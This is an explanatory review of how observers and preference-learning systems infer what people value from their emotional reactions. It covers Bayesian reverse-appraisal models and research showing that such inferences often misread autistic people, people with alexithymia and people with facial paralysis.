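# Inferring values from emotional reactions when people express emotion atypically: autism, alexithymia and facial paralysis

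## Reading what people value from how they react

Reaction-reading means inferring what a person wants or values from their emotional response to an event. People do it all the time, and so do some machines, such as EMPATHIC, a system that learns rewards from people's faces. Suppose a household robot cooks two new dishes for someone, a lentil stew and a fish curry. The person smiles while eating the stew. They enjoy the curry more, but their face stays still while they eat it. If the robot treats a smile as approval and a missing smile as indifference, it will wrongly infer that they prefer the stew and cook it more often.

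The robot is a preference learner, a system that uses evidence such as choices, ratings or reactions to estimate what a person wants. Anyone can sometimes enjoy a meal without smiling, but observers often misread the feelings of autistic people, people with alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings) and people with facial paralysis.

### From event to expression and back

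According to appraisal theories of emotion, when something happens, such as the curry arriving, a person judges whether it is good or bad given their desires, here a taste for sour and hot food. This judgment, called an appraisal, causes an emotion, which may then produce a visible expression. An observer sees the curry and the face and has to reason backwards to the person's desires. Some researchers call this "reverse appraisal".

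Bayes' rule gives the backward step a precise form:

P(values | reaction, event) ∝ P(reaction | values, event) × P(values)

The left side is the probability that the person holds certain values, given the reaction and the event. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every candidate set of values and then scales the results to add up to one. P(values) is the prior, which is what the observer believes about the person's values before seeing any reaction. The other factor is the probability of this reaction to this event if the person held those values. It depends on the observer's expression model, which is an assumption about how likely each visible reaction is, given an inner appraisal.

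Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the same inference with the hidden emotion made explicit:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

Here b and d are the person's beliefs and desires, o is the outcome of the event, e is the emotion and x is the expression. The last term describes the appraisal, and P(x | e) is the expression model. The observer never sees the emotion, so the formula sums over all the emotions the person might be feeling. When someone has just tasted a dish, the appraisal step is almost certain, because people who like a dish generally enjoy eating it. Nearly all the uncertainty is then in the expression model, and only two parts of the shorter formula can go wrong.

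It helps to compare two hypotheses directly:

P(likes | no smile) / P(dislikes | no smile) = [P(no smile | likes) / P(no smile | dislikes)] × [P(likes) / P(dislikes)]

If a person smiles at most food they like, the fraction in the first bracket is well below one, and a still face is good evidence of dislike. The fraction is close to one for someone who seldom smiles at anything, so their still face should barely change the robot's estimate of whether they like the food. A robot that uses the first person's fraction for the second will wrongly treat a still face as good evidence of dislike, even if its arithmetic is correct.

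### Models of how people read emotion

Children begin to reason this way in their second year. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, 18-month-olds inferred from an adult's positive and negative reactions that the adult liked a food the child did not, while 14-month-olds failed to. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) cite that result in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* and ask whether adults make such inferences as Bayes' rule prescribes.

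Wu and colleagues had participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on the plane or that he was on a safe flight. Participants learned what happened to John and saw a photograph of Grace's face as she heard the news. One group of 57 people rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was beforehand, which gave the prior. Another 45 rated how plausible each face was for each combination, which gave the expression model. The product of the two had a correlation of 0.954 with the judgments of a separate group of 52, who inferred Grace's state of mind from the outcome and her face.

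Participants inferred Grace's desires well but her beliefs poorly, though they did better on beliefs when they also saw her face as she anticipated the news. In another version, Grace puts an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee, and participants combined her expression with her action. When she looked pleased and surprised that John had survived, they inferred that she had wanted him to live and had thought the powder was sugar, although the researchers had designed her expression to match a belief that it was poison. Participants gave more weight to the assumption that people seldom try to poison someone they want alive than to the surprise on her face. A model that ignored Grace's expressions fitted participants' judgments poorly, with correlations between 0.085 and 0.528 across the experiments.

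These fits are impressive, but they measure agreement about how faces show emotion, which is narrower than accuracy. Grace is fictional, and Wu and colleagues made her face by a rule. It was positive if the outcome matched her desire and negative if it did not, with surprise mixed in if her belief was false. Participants who "recovered" her desire had agreed with that rule. The model's assumptions about expressions came from other participants' ratings, so the high correlation shows that people reason consistently from shared assumptions about faces. It would be just as high if those assumptions were wrong about a particular person. Wu and colleagues state as a premise that people can infer some emotional content from faces "within a well-specified context and shared cultural knowledge".

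Ong and colleagues are more explicit about how observers make mistakes. An observer appraises the event on the other person's behalf, and may focus on features that don't matter to that person or be wrong about what the person believed and wanted. They also point out that several models, including Wu and colleagues', assume perfect emotion recognition and infer mental states directly from facial expressions. Their own experiments used gambles, where everyone can be presumed to want money, and a Bayesian model accurately predicted how participants combined the size of a win with the player's facial expression.

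In a later test with richer material, *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) used 604 pairs, each a written scenario and a photograph of a professional actor portraying it, to find out which information best predicted people's judgments when they had both. The scenario alone predicted them best (correlation 0.865), followed by a Bayesian combination of scenario and face (0.840) and the face alone (0.660). Faces improved the prediction only for happiness and amusement. Human observers, then, rely mostly on the situation. The robot at the dinner table can rely on it less, because the situation is only that a person is eating curry, and the robot has to infer whether that person likes it. It therefore has to rely on the face, and in particular on a smile, the kind of expression that people most readily take into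 account.

Models of how people read emotions can also be built into machines. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) turns the chain from outcome to appraisal to emotion to face into a computer program with randomness built in, and uses a neural network to learn the expression model from images. The example data came from computer-generated faces of standardised gender and race that varied only in emotional expression. A network trained on such faces learns a single mapping from feeling to face for everyone, but the framework does not require this. Ong and colleagues list individual differences in appraisal and behaviour among the sources of uncertainty that a model should represent. They also describe how a program could give separate populations their own parameters, although this would still require collecting data from those populations.

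Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, propose a formal model that deals directly with values and uses logic where the others use probability. In their definition, an agent feels joy about an action with respect to a value v if and only if the agent holds v, believes that v is now the case, and believes that v was not the case before the action. An observer often sees joy or distress without knowing which value is behind it. In their example, a robot's user is distressed at dropping a cup of coffee, and may care about the cup or the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and shows no distress, the robot can rule out the cup and conclude that the user cares about the coffee.

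The method rules out values using arguments that attack one another. An observed emotion supports an "ordinary argument" that the person holds a value. When an action usually brings about some result and the person does not express the expected emotion, the observer builds a "blocking argument" against the corresponding value. This is sensible for the empty cup, but with the curry it wrongly treats the missing smile as an argument that the person does not care for curry. Under Luo and colleagues' definitions, blocking arguments attack ordinary ones and nothing attacks a blocking argument, so a single missing smile defeats every argument from earlier smiles over the same dish. A probabilistic observer can allow for some people smiling less, but the logical version cannot represent this, though Luo and colleagues offer a three-page proposal and not a finished system.

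### Autism, alexithymia and facial paralysis

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that involves difficulties in social communication and interaction, and restricted or repetitive behaviour or interests. Estimates of how common it is have risen. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits* cites about 1.9%, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds (3.2%) at its monitoring sites in 2022.

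Alexithymia is a trait that everyone has to some degree, not a diagnosis. Researchers commonly measure it with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire where a score of 61 or more counts as high. Around 10% of the general population have problematically high levels, according to *Exploring Candidate Gene Studies and Alexithymia*, with reported ranges of 9 to 17% for men and 5 to 10% for women.

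Autism and alexithymia overlap heavily. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, pooled nine studies that used a cut-off for high alexithymia and found it in 49.93% of autistic participants, against 4.89% of the comparison groups. A second meta-analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, found rates of 41.0% among 497 autistic participants and 4.9% among 508 others. Most of this evidence comes from autistic people without intellectual disability or language difficulties, who can fill in a questionnaire about their feelings, so the rate across the whole spectrum is uncertain.

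Autism and alexithymia are still distinct. About half of autistic people do not score as alexithymic, and most people who do are not autistic. If roughly 3% of a population is autistic and half of those have high alexithymia, they make up only about a sixth of the 10% of people who score above the alexithymia cut-off. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, add that brain imaging links the two to different networks. For a preference learner, an autism diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to how much a person's face will show.

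Facial paralysis is a partial or complete loss of facial movement, present from birth or acquired later. The most common acquired form is Bell's palsy, a sudden and usually temporary weakness on one side of the face that affects very roughly 15 to 30 people in 100,000 each year. Moebius syndrome, which is present from birth, paralyses the face and limits sideways eye movement. It is much rarer, with estimates of about 2 to 20 cases per million births. Facial difference is a wider term for any visible difference in the face's structure, appearance or movement, including scars, birthmarks and cleft lip as well as paralysis. How common it is depends on how noticeable a difference must be to count. Many people with a facial difference smile and frown in the ordinary way.

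### Four ways the inference fails

The formula separates errors that look alike from the outside.

- Absent reaction: the person appraises the dish as good and nothing moves. On a completely paralysed face this happens whatever the person feels, so the fraction in the first bracket above is exactly one and the face carries no information about the food. An observer who expects smiles will still take the stillness for dislike.
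- Weaker reaction: the smile comes, but it is small or brief. An observer who judges liking by the size of the smile ranks the dish too low, and software that registers an expression only above a threshold may record none. Trevisan and colleagues cite several studies in which autistic children were generally less expressive than comparison children.
- Differently shaped reaction: the face moves, and the observer assigns the movement to another feeling. A smile on a face with one paralysed side can look like a smirk. Here the observer has what seems to be positive evidence of contempt, which may do more damage than no evidence.
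- Wrong prior: the observer reads the reaction correctly and still gets the values wrong. Someone convinced that autistic people dislike company may notice an autistic guest's real pleasure at a party and put it down to the food.

All four differ from deliberate concealment. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), for example, a woman hides her disgust at a joke about reality television with exaggerated laughter.

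More observation corrects only one of the four problems, a bad prior. Over n meals with independent reactions of the same kind, the fraction in the first bracket enters the calculation n times, while the prior enters once. The evidence will therefore eventually outweigh a bad prior, provided the expression model is right, the reactions carry some information and the prior did not rule out the truth. But if the expression model is wrong because the observer misjudges an absent, weak or differently shaped reaction, each further meal can push the estimate further in the same wrong direction. After watching its user eat curry with a still face thirty times, the robot will be more confident than before that they do not like it.

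## Posed facial expressions of autistic adults and how well others recognise them

Researchers can test an observer's expression model by asking other people to pose emotions and counting how often the observer names the right emotion from their faces. The experimenter chooses the emotion, so the correct answer is known. But someone who can make a happy face on request may not make one when a meal pleases them.

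Most early studies of how well others recognise autistic people's posed expressions used five or six raters, all non-autistic. Other autistic people might easily read expressions that these raters misread. Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* by having both autistic and non-autistic people pose the expressions and judge them.

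### Three ways of posing six emotions

Fifteen autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posed happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, anger and disgust under three sets of instructions, always in the same order. In the standard condition, they posed each emotion as well as they could. An autistic person's face might be hard to read in this condition because their mental picture of the expression, which Brewer and colleagues call a representation, differs from other people's. Alternatively, the person might not realise how much others learn from a face, or might have a poor sense of what their own facial muscles are doing.

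The other two conditions were meant to rule out those last two explanations. In the "communicate" condition, participants drew a card naming an emotion and posed it for the experimenter to guess. If autistic posers had merely overlooked the communicative purpose of expressions, they should have improved more than the others. In the "mirror" condition, participants watched themselves on a camera screen, which should have helped autistic posers most if they had trouble feeling their own movements. A gap that persisted in all three conditions would suggest that the mental picture was the cause.

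Two raters then picked one frame from each video, at the point where the expression was complete. The researchers turned these frames into 486 greyscale pictures with the hair cropped out. Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic judges each saw 432 of the pictures for 0.8 seconds at a time, chose one of the six emotions and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Ten of the autistic judges and four of the non-autistic judges had also posed expressions for the study, and the main analysis left out their answers to their own faces.

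The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In each cell the first number is for non-autistic posers and the second for autistic posers.

| Emotion | Non-autistic judges, standard | Non-autistic judges, communicate | Non-autistic judges, mirror | Autistic judges, standard | Autistic judges, communicate | Autistic judges, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 88 / 67 | 82 / 66 | 85 / 73 | 90 / 77 | 84 / 73 | 93 / 74 |
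| Sadness | 44 / 52 | 46 / 48 | 53 / 63 | 49 / 57 | 54 / 47 | 53 / 56 |
| Surprise | 44 / 46 | 52 / 53 | 55 / 50 | 41 / 44 | 54 / 57 | 62 / 51 |
| Fear | 28 / 36 | 42 / 45 | 45 / 29 | 24 / 25 | 29 / 34 | 34 / 30 |
| Disgust | 53 / 51 | 55 / 54 | 50 / 46 | 47 / 46 | 64 / 63 | 41 / 48 |
| Anger | 57 / 51 | 61 / 63 | 64 / 52 | 31 / 34 | 38 / 42 | 34 / 40 |

Overall, judges recognised 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). Brewer and colleagues found no significant interaction between the poser's group and the emotion, and took this to suggest that the deficit applied to all six emotions. But in their table, averaged over the three conditions and both groups of judges, recognition of happiness was 87% for non-autistic posers and 72% for autistic posers, while recognition of the other five emotions together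 was 47% for both. In the standard condition, non-autistic judges were somewhat better at recognising sadness and fear on autistic faces than on non-autistic ones.

A problem confined to happiness is still serious for reaction-reading, because the dinner robot looks for a smile. In the standard condition, non-autistic judges missed 12% of happy expressions posed by non-autistic people and 33% of those posed by autistic people. If people seldom mistake other expressions for happiness, an observer who sees no happiness in an autistic person's face and assumes the 12% rate will overstate the evidence against happiness by a factor of nearly three. The judges' confidence didn't differ significantly between the two groups of posers, so they had little sense of doing worse with the autistic group.

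### The argument for idiosyncratic differences

People recognised both groups' expressions more often when the posers were trying to communicate (54%) or could see themselves (53%) than in the standard condition (49%). Autistic posers improved no more than non-autistic posers, so Brewer and colleagues concluded that the two groups had different mental pictures of the expressions.

Autistic people might share a common style of expression that outsiders have not learned, or each might depart from the usual expression in their own way. Brewer and colleagues reasoned that a shared style should make autistic judges better at reading autistic faces. They found no such advantage, since the gap in recognition between autistic and non-autistic posers did not depend significantly on whether the judge was autistic. They therefore called the differences idiosyncratic.

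This conclusion depends on finding no effect with only 27 judges. In the raw averages, the gap between non-autistic and autistic posers was 3.3 percentage points for non-autistic judges and 1.3 for autistic judges. If autistic people shared a style of expression, we would expect the gap to be smaller for autistic judges, as it was here. The difference is far too small to show that a shared style exists, but a study of this size could easily have missed a modest advantage.

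Autistic judges also recognised their own expressions (63%) better than those of other autistic people (50%), which fits the idea that each person has their own style. But people in general may be good at recognising their own expressions. The four non-autistic judges who saw their own faces had an even larger advantage (81% against 56%), though with so few people it fell just short of significance.

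The reasoning also has a gap, because some shared styles of expression would not help anyone. Suppose autistic people all smile a little less broadly than others. A faint smile is hard to see, even for people whose own smiles are faint. Autistic judges would have an advantage only if autistic faces showed a clear signal that others did not know how to read.

The still images also limit the conclusion because they don't show how fast a smile forms or how the mouth and eyes move together. If autistic people share a characteristic timing, neither group of judges could have seen it. Brewer and colleagues say that subgroups of autistic people may share a common style, perhaps depending on alexithymia, and that their sample was too small to find them.

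The statistical test treats the judges as a sample of a wider population but averages over the posers. Its result suggests that new judges would also find these 15 autistic people slightly harder to read than these 12 non-autistic people. With so few posers, a different 15 autistic people could produce a different result, especially if autistic people's expressions are as idiosyncratic as Brewer and colleagues believe.

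### Studies that found better recognition

Results differed for other groups of autistic posers. In *Recognizing Posed and Evoked Facial Expressions from Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Faso, Sasson and Pinkham (2014) photographed six autistic and six non-autistic adults showing happiness, sadness, anger, fear and a neutral face, both on request and while reliving emotional memories. Thirty-eight observers recognised the autistic adults' expressions more accurately than the non-autistic adults' (p = 0.039), although the researchers had predicted the reverse.

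The higher accuracy for autistic faces came mainly from anger, according to a review by Webster, Wang and Li (2021), *Posed vs. Genuine Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Autism*. But observers recognised happiness less well on autistic faces, as Brewer and colleagues had also found. The observers also rated the autistic expressions as more intense and much less natural. Intense expressions were easier to recognise in both groups (a correlation of 0.55), which may explain why observers recognised the autistic expressions more accurately even though they looked less natural.

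The largest body of evidence on posed expressions is Lampi's 2023 dissertation, *Non-Autistic People Accurately Recognize Autistic People's Emotional Expressions*, which has five studies and 1,188 participants. Non-autistic people recognised autistic people's posed expressions better than those of non-autistic people. Rebecca Brewer and Geoffrey Bird, who both worked on the 2015 experiment, co-authored a journal article on the same question, *Non-autistic adults can recognize posed autistic facial expressions* (Lampi, Brewer and colleagues, 2023).

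Lampi argues that these results are incompatible with the idea that autistic people have different mental pictures of emotional expressions, and that such differences therefore cannot explain why others misunderstand them in live interactions. The first step is persuasive, at least for the conventional expressions that people pose in experiments, because if someone's picture of a happy face were wrong, their attempt to make one should be harder to recognise. Lampi accepts autistic people's reports that others misread their emotions, and looks for other causes. One possibility is that a person knows what a happy face looks like but doesn't make one when happy.

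Much of the disagreement between the studies could be due to who posed the expressions. A study that happens to recruit several emphatic autistic posers will find that autistic faces are easy to read, and having hundreds of judges does not make the posers more representative. Results for individual emotions also vary between studies. In an experiment that Webster and colleagues describe, autistic children were worse than other children at posing sadness and somewhat better at surprise and disgust, a pattern that neither of the adult studies found. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that posed autistic expressions are harder to recognise. The evidence that posed happiness is harder to recognise is stronger, but it comes from two small studies.

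### Measuring the movements

A recognition score depends on the judge as well as the face. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) measured how faces moved instead of using judges. They recorded 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults, matched for age, sex and IQ, showing anger, happiness and sadness.

In the cued condition, participants moved from a neutral face to the emotion and back again, in time with a series of beeps. In the spoken condition, they expressed the emotion while saying "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist". Each participant expressed each emotion 16 times per condition, giving 2,448 recordings in each condition. Participants were told to imagine the emotion as strongly as possible and to reproduce their own genuine expression of it. Brewer and colleagues, in their "communicate" condition, had instead asked for an expression that another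 person could identify.

A phone camera tracked the face with infrared dots, and software converted the recordings into 44 measures of activation, each scored from zero to one, such as how far the left corner of the mouth rises into a smile. The researchers also transferred every recording to the same computer-generated face to calculate jerkiness, or how abruptly 68 points on the face speed up or slow down. Using the same face matters because some studies have found slight differences in face shape between autistic and non-autistic people, which could otherwise look like differences in movement. The analysis also adjusted for alexithymia, which was itself associated with less distinct angry and happy expressions.

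The groups differed by far the most when expressing happiness. At the peak of the cued expression, 20 of the 44 measures differed between them. Autistic participants raised the corners of their mouths less (F = 15.67 on the left and 14.97 on the right) and raised their cheeks less (F = 10.43 and 11.05). They also narrowed their eyes less and puckered their lips more, so their smiles were smaller and did not "reach the eyes". When participants spoke, only five measures differed on average over the sentence. Smiling was not one of them, although autistic participants smiled less at the start of the sentence. They also lowered their brows less throughout.

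An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so it is not an effect size. A rough conversion, which treats each participant as one observation and allows for the adjustment for alexithymia, gives a difference in cued smiles of between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations, which is large. Even so, if an autistic and a non-autistic participant were picked at random, the autistic person would have the broader smile between one time in seven and one time in four.

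For anger, autistic participants relied less on their eyebrows and more on their mouths. They lowered their brows less in both conditions (F = 4.91 cued and 3.70 spoken) and raised their upper lips more while speaking (F = 3.94 and 4.70 on the two sides). Their mouths also moved more jerkily in the cued condition, but not during speech. In groups of this size, an F of about 4 is close to the usual threshold for a single test, and there were 44 tests for each emotion. Keating and colleagues corrected for the number of tests by repeatedly shuffling participants' data between the groups to see what differences chance alone would produce. The brow difference appeared in both conditions, which strengthens the evidence for anger, but it is still weaker than the evidence for happiness.

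For sadness, autistic and non-autistic participants differed on only one measure at the peak of the cued expression, a slight forward movement of the jaw. Autistic participants raised their upper lips more while speaking sadly (F = 8.39 and 9.63), and briefly as they moved into the cued expression. Jerkiness did not differ for sadness. Keating and colleagues had predicted, based on studies of arm and head movements, that autistic people's faces would generally move more jerkily, but the results mostly did not support this.

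### Can the differences be both shared and idiosyncratic?

Keating and colleagues found that autistic participants smiled less on average and that, in the same recordings, their expressions were more idiosyncratic than those of non-autistic participants. These findings are compatible because a group's average can shift while its members also vary a great deal. *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful* summarises earlier studies that also reported more variability in how autistic children's faces move.

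The two studies therefore conflict only if we read Brewer and colleagues as saying that autistic people's expressions have nothing in common. A smaller posed smile is a difference that autistic people share, but it is a weaker signal and would not help autistic judges, so it is compatible with the 2015 recognition scores.

Keating and colleagues also report a result that weakens the original argument for idiosyncrasy. Non-autistic participants whose faces moved more consistently from one spoken repetition to the next were better at recognising emotions in others, and this consistency accounted for 42% of the variation in their scores. Nothing about autistic participants' own expressions predicted how well they recognised other people's. If autistic people don't use their own expressions as a guide to others', they might share a distinctive style and still be no better at reading autistic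 faces. The lack of an advantage would then be only weak evidence against a shared style.

In *Autistic and non-autistic faces may “speak a different language” when expressing emotion*, a University of Birmingham press release about the study, senior author Jennifer Cook compares the two groups' expressions to different languages. The comparison fits the average differences between the groups better than the idiosyncratic ones, because people share a language with others. The study did not test whether anyone misread the recorded expressions. Cook says the team is now investigating whether each group misunderstands the other's expressions.

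### What this means for a single autistic expression model

Suppose the designers of the dinner robot build one "autistic" expression model from recordings of autistic volunteers, and the robot switches to it whenever its user is autistic. How much this would help depends on how large the shared difference is compared with the variation among autistic people.

A simple calculation makes the comparison concrete. Let Δ be the difference between the average autistic and the average non-autistic smile when people are happy, measured in standard deviations of the variation among autistic people. The robot has to predict how broadly a particular autistic user smiles when happy. Its average squared error depends on which average it uses:

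- with the non-autistic average: Δ² + 1
- with the autistic average: 1

The remaining error comes from variation among autistic people, which no group average can remove. For the cued smiles, where Δ is between 1 and 1.5, the autistic model would eliminate roughly 50% to 70% of the squared error. For the lowered brow in cued anger, where Δ is about 0.6 to 0.8, it would eliminate roughly 25% to 40%. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because they use the average variation within the two groups and the autistic participants varied more. For smiles during speech, where there was no reliable average difference between the groups, the autistic model might not help at all.

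It would harm some users. A robot that expects all autistic people to smile faintly will mistake an ordinary polite smile for delight. If its user is as expressive as the posers in Faso and colleagues' study, it could conclude that they love a stew they merely tolerate. It would also matter whether the volunteers' recordings showed posed or unposed expressions. Keating and colleagues warn that posed faces may exaggerate the differences between the groups, and note that in the earlier photographs autistic people's happiness was harder to recognise only when they posed it.

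One model of autistic expressions would be enough if the differences were entirely shared, but the robot would have to learn each user's expressions separately if they were entirely idiosyncratic. Brewer and colleagues make the same point about teaching autistic people to produce more recognisable expressions. A standard programme could work for shared differences, but idiosyncratic ones would require measuring how each person's expressions differ from the usual ones. The present evidence favours a mixture, in which a group model is at best a better starting point than the non-autistic one. Learning about its own user would improve the robot's inferences further to the extent that the person reacts consistently, for example by smiling in the same unusual way when happy.

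## Spontaneous reactions of autistic children and adults

The dinner robot has to learn from its user's spontaneous facial expressions during meals, and never asks them to pose. A spontaneous smile can reveal something about a person's values because their appraisal of the dish helps to cause it. The robot couldn't use a posed smile this way, since it would result from an instruction rather than the person's taste in food.

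Posed and spontaneous expressions also depend on partly different brain systems. In *Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Trevisan (2018) describes spontaneous expressions as automatic reactions controlled by a system below the cortex, whereas people make posed expressions deliberately, usually to communicate. For example, the muscle around the eye that tightens in a smile of real pleasure is hard to contract on purpose. Someone whose posed smile looks odd may therefore still smile readily at food.

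### Pooled results on frequency, intensity and quality

Trevisan's thesis includes a meta-analysis of 39 studies, from 37 articles and dissertations, that compared the facial expressions of 684 autistic and 674 non-autistic people. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative number means the autistic groups scored lower. For reaction time, a positive number means they were slower.

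| Aspect of expression | Results pooled | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency or duration | 18 | −0.38 | −0.70 to −0.07 |
| Intensity | 9 | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.09 |
| Quality (how natural it looks) | 11 | −1.03 | −1.33 to −0.73 |
| Fit with the social situation | 8 | −1.27 | −1.93 to −0.60 |
| Accuracy of posed expressions | 9 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.15 |
| Accuracy of automatic mimicry | 7 | −0.55 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
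| Reaction time | 5 | 0.09 | −0.29 to 0.47 |

Autistic people made expressions less often or for less time, but the groups overlapped a great deal. If expressiveness follows a bell curve in both groups, a gap of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen autistic person would be more expressive than a randomly chosen non-autistic person about two times in five. Results also varied between studies, from −2.37 to 0.76, and the autistic group was at least slightly more expressive in six of the 18 comparisons.

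The intensity of expressions hardly differed between autistic and non-autistic people, which suggests that a robot would more often encounter a missing smile than a faint one. However, only one of the nine intensity results, from a study of pleasant and unpleasant smells, involved anything like a reaction to food. The others came from posed expressions, storytelling, pictures of faces or emotional scenes, and startling noises and puffs of air. An average difference near zero could also hide very strong expressions in some autistic people and very weak ones in others.

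The largest differences were in how odd the expressions looked and how well they suited the social situation. The studies of social fit mostly watched young children and counted, for example, how often they shared a smile with their mother. In one 1987 study, autistic children were less likely than comparison children to share their pleasure with an adult, but more likely to show it while absorbed in an activity of their own. A smile at a toy is good evidence that the child likes the toy, whether or not the child looks up, so a preference learner that counts only shared smiles will miss this evidence.

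Trevisan found larger differences for unprompted expressions (−0.38) than for requested ones (−0.16). Differences were also larger in studies of younger people and of people with intellectual disabilities (−0.73, against −0.20 for people with intellectual ability in the normal range). They were smaller when researchers matched the groups on both age and intellectual level (−0.18) than when they matched on only one (−0.49).

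The effects of age, intellectual ability and posing are hard to separate. In Trevisan's list, the autistic participants averaged at least nine years old in every study that asked people to pose. All ten studies of children who averaged under six recorded unprompted behaviour, and none described its autistic children as having intellectual ability in the normal range. Unprompted expressions may therefore have differed more than posed ones partly because the children were younger or had intellectual disabilities. Trevisan warns that differences in method could have distorted these comparisons.

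### A play session designed for autistic children

Researchers who compare reactions to the same toys or films, and assume that everyone likes them equally, will also mistake differences in taste for differences in expression. A child who finds a toy boring will smile at it less, even if their face shows pleasure in the ordinary way.

Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?*, argue that earlier studies had always used situations suited to non-autistic people. They instead observed 37 autistic and 39 non-autistic children, aged 27 to 56 months, in a room of objects likely to interest autistic children. Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues (2018) had developed this setting for *What interests young autistic children?*, using earlier research and a survey of 61 autism professionals. The room held 34 objects in one version and 40 in another, including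 books and magnetic letters and numbers.

Each session lasted about 30 minutes. In free play, the children did as they liked. In semi-free play, they still chose the objects, but an adult copied what they did or switched the object on. In semi-structured play, the adult presented 11 new objects from a box, one at a time. A second period of free play followed. The adult did not discourage hand-flapping or any other repetitive behaviour unless a child might get hurt.

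Two students with no special knowledge of autism coded the videos without knowing which children were autistic. They marked a smile as positive, no expression as neutral, and a frown, crying, downturned lips or a fearful open mouth as negative. They used "unknown" when they saw an emotion but could not tell whether it was positive, negative or neutral, and a separate code when they could not see the face. The coders agreed well on how often each code applied (an intraclass correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and for how long (0.84).

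The coders marked at least one unknown emotion in 16 of the 37 autistic children (43%) and in none of the 39 non-autistic children. The table shows the average number of seconds per child.

| Play period | Positive, autistic | Positive, non-autistic | Unknown, autistic | Autistic children with any unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free play, both spells | 25 | 24 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Semi-free play | 14 | 14 | 1.9 | 7 |
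| Semi-structured play | 59 | 104 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Whole session | 98 | 142 | 14.1 | 16 |

Fourteen seconds is a small part of a session, but children's faces in both groups were neutral for almost 90% of the time that coders could see them. A robot that read every neutral face as indifference would conclude that children care about very little in a room full of toys. When autistic children did visibly show an emotion, coders could not tell whether it was positive or negative about 12% of the time. These moments were unevenly spread across the children. The 16 who had any averaged about eight episodes and a total of 33 seconds per child, and one child had 161 seconds.

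Jacques and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in positive or negative emotion, and concluded that autistic children's expressions are as positive as other children's in a setting that suits them. However, a study of this size could easily have missed a real difference, and the autistic children smiled for about a third less time over the whole session (p = 0.063). But the entire gap arose in semi-structured play, when the adult chose the objects. When the children chose for themselves, the two groups smiled for almost exactly the same time.

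We would expect this pattern if autistic children smile as much as others at things they have chosen. It might also be due to chance, or to the particular objects in the box. The study had no comparison session with ordinary toys, so it cannot show that the setting made the difference. Jacques and colleagues cite earlier research in which 45% of young autistic children showed no positive emotion while playing with an adult and a standard set of toys. In their own sessions, only 8% of autistic children never smiled, although the two studies measured emotion differently.

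### What were the children doing when coders could not read them?

If unreadable expressions tended to appear during a child's favourite activities, an observer would lose evidence about what the child values most. For example, a robot might detect many clear smiles at a toy car but only puzzling expressions at the magnetic letters, and wrongly infer that the child preferred the car.

The study does not show whether this happens. The only actions that Jacques and colleagues report are three repetitive behaviours: hand-flapping, arm movements and looking at objects from very close up. During each behaviour, only two or three of the 37 autistic children ever showed an unknown emotion, while six to nine showed a positive one and none showed a negative one. Most of the children who showed unknown emotions therefore never did so while flapping their hands, for example. Jacques and colleagues also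 do not say which object, if any, a child was using when an unknown emotion appeared.

Unknown emotions took up about 2% of the visible time in free play, when children followed their own interests, and about 1% in semi-structured play. But one child accounted for almost half of the free-play total, so the difference is poor evidence for a general pattern.

Researchers could probably use the existing recordings to find out whether unreadable expressions cluster around the objects a child returns to most. For the 2018 study, Jacques and colleagues had already coded which objects each child explored and for how long. The children in the later study were a subset of the same group, so the two sets of codes could be matched. DeWeerdt (2019), in *People with autism sometimes give ambiguous looks*, reports that Elina Birmingham, who supervised Trevisan's thesis, was investigating whether autistic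 people are more expressive when they talk about a special interest or a favourite toy.

If an unreadable expression does show emotion, the observer learns that the child cares about something that is happening, but not whether they like it. The sensible response is to pay attention and look for other evidence. Software that must label every face as positive, negative or neutral cannot do this, and will either discard the reaction or guess. Jacques and colleagues caution that some of these movements may not express emotion. They suggest asking autistic people about their own feelings and repeating the study with autistic observers, who might read some of the expressions that these coders could not.

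### People who show more and people who show less

Autistic people differ from one another in how expressive they are. In *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) used software to measure the expressions of 124 autistic children and adults as they watched funny home videos. On average, they showed less joy than a comparison group of 41 people, but the researchers classified 35 of them (28%) as over-responsive and the other 89 as under-responsive. In *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, Briot, Pizano and colleagues (2021) report that low expressiveness was associated with social withdrawal and high expressiveness with impulsivity.

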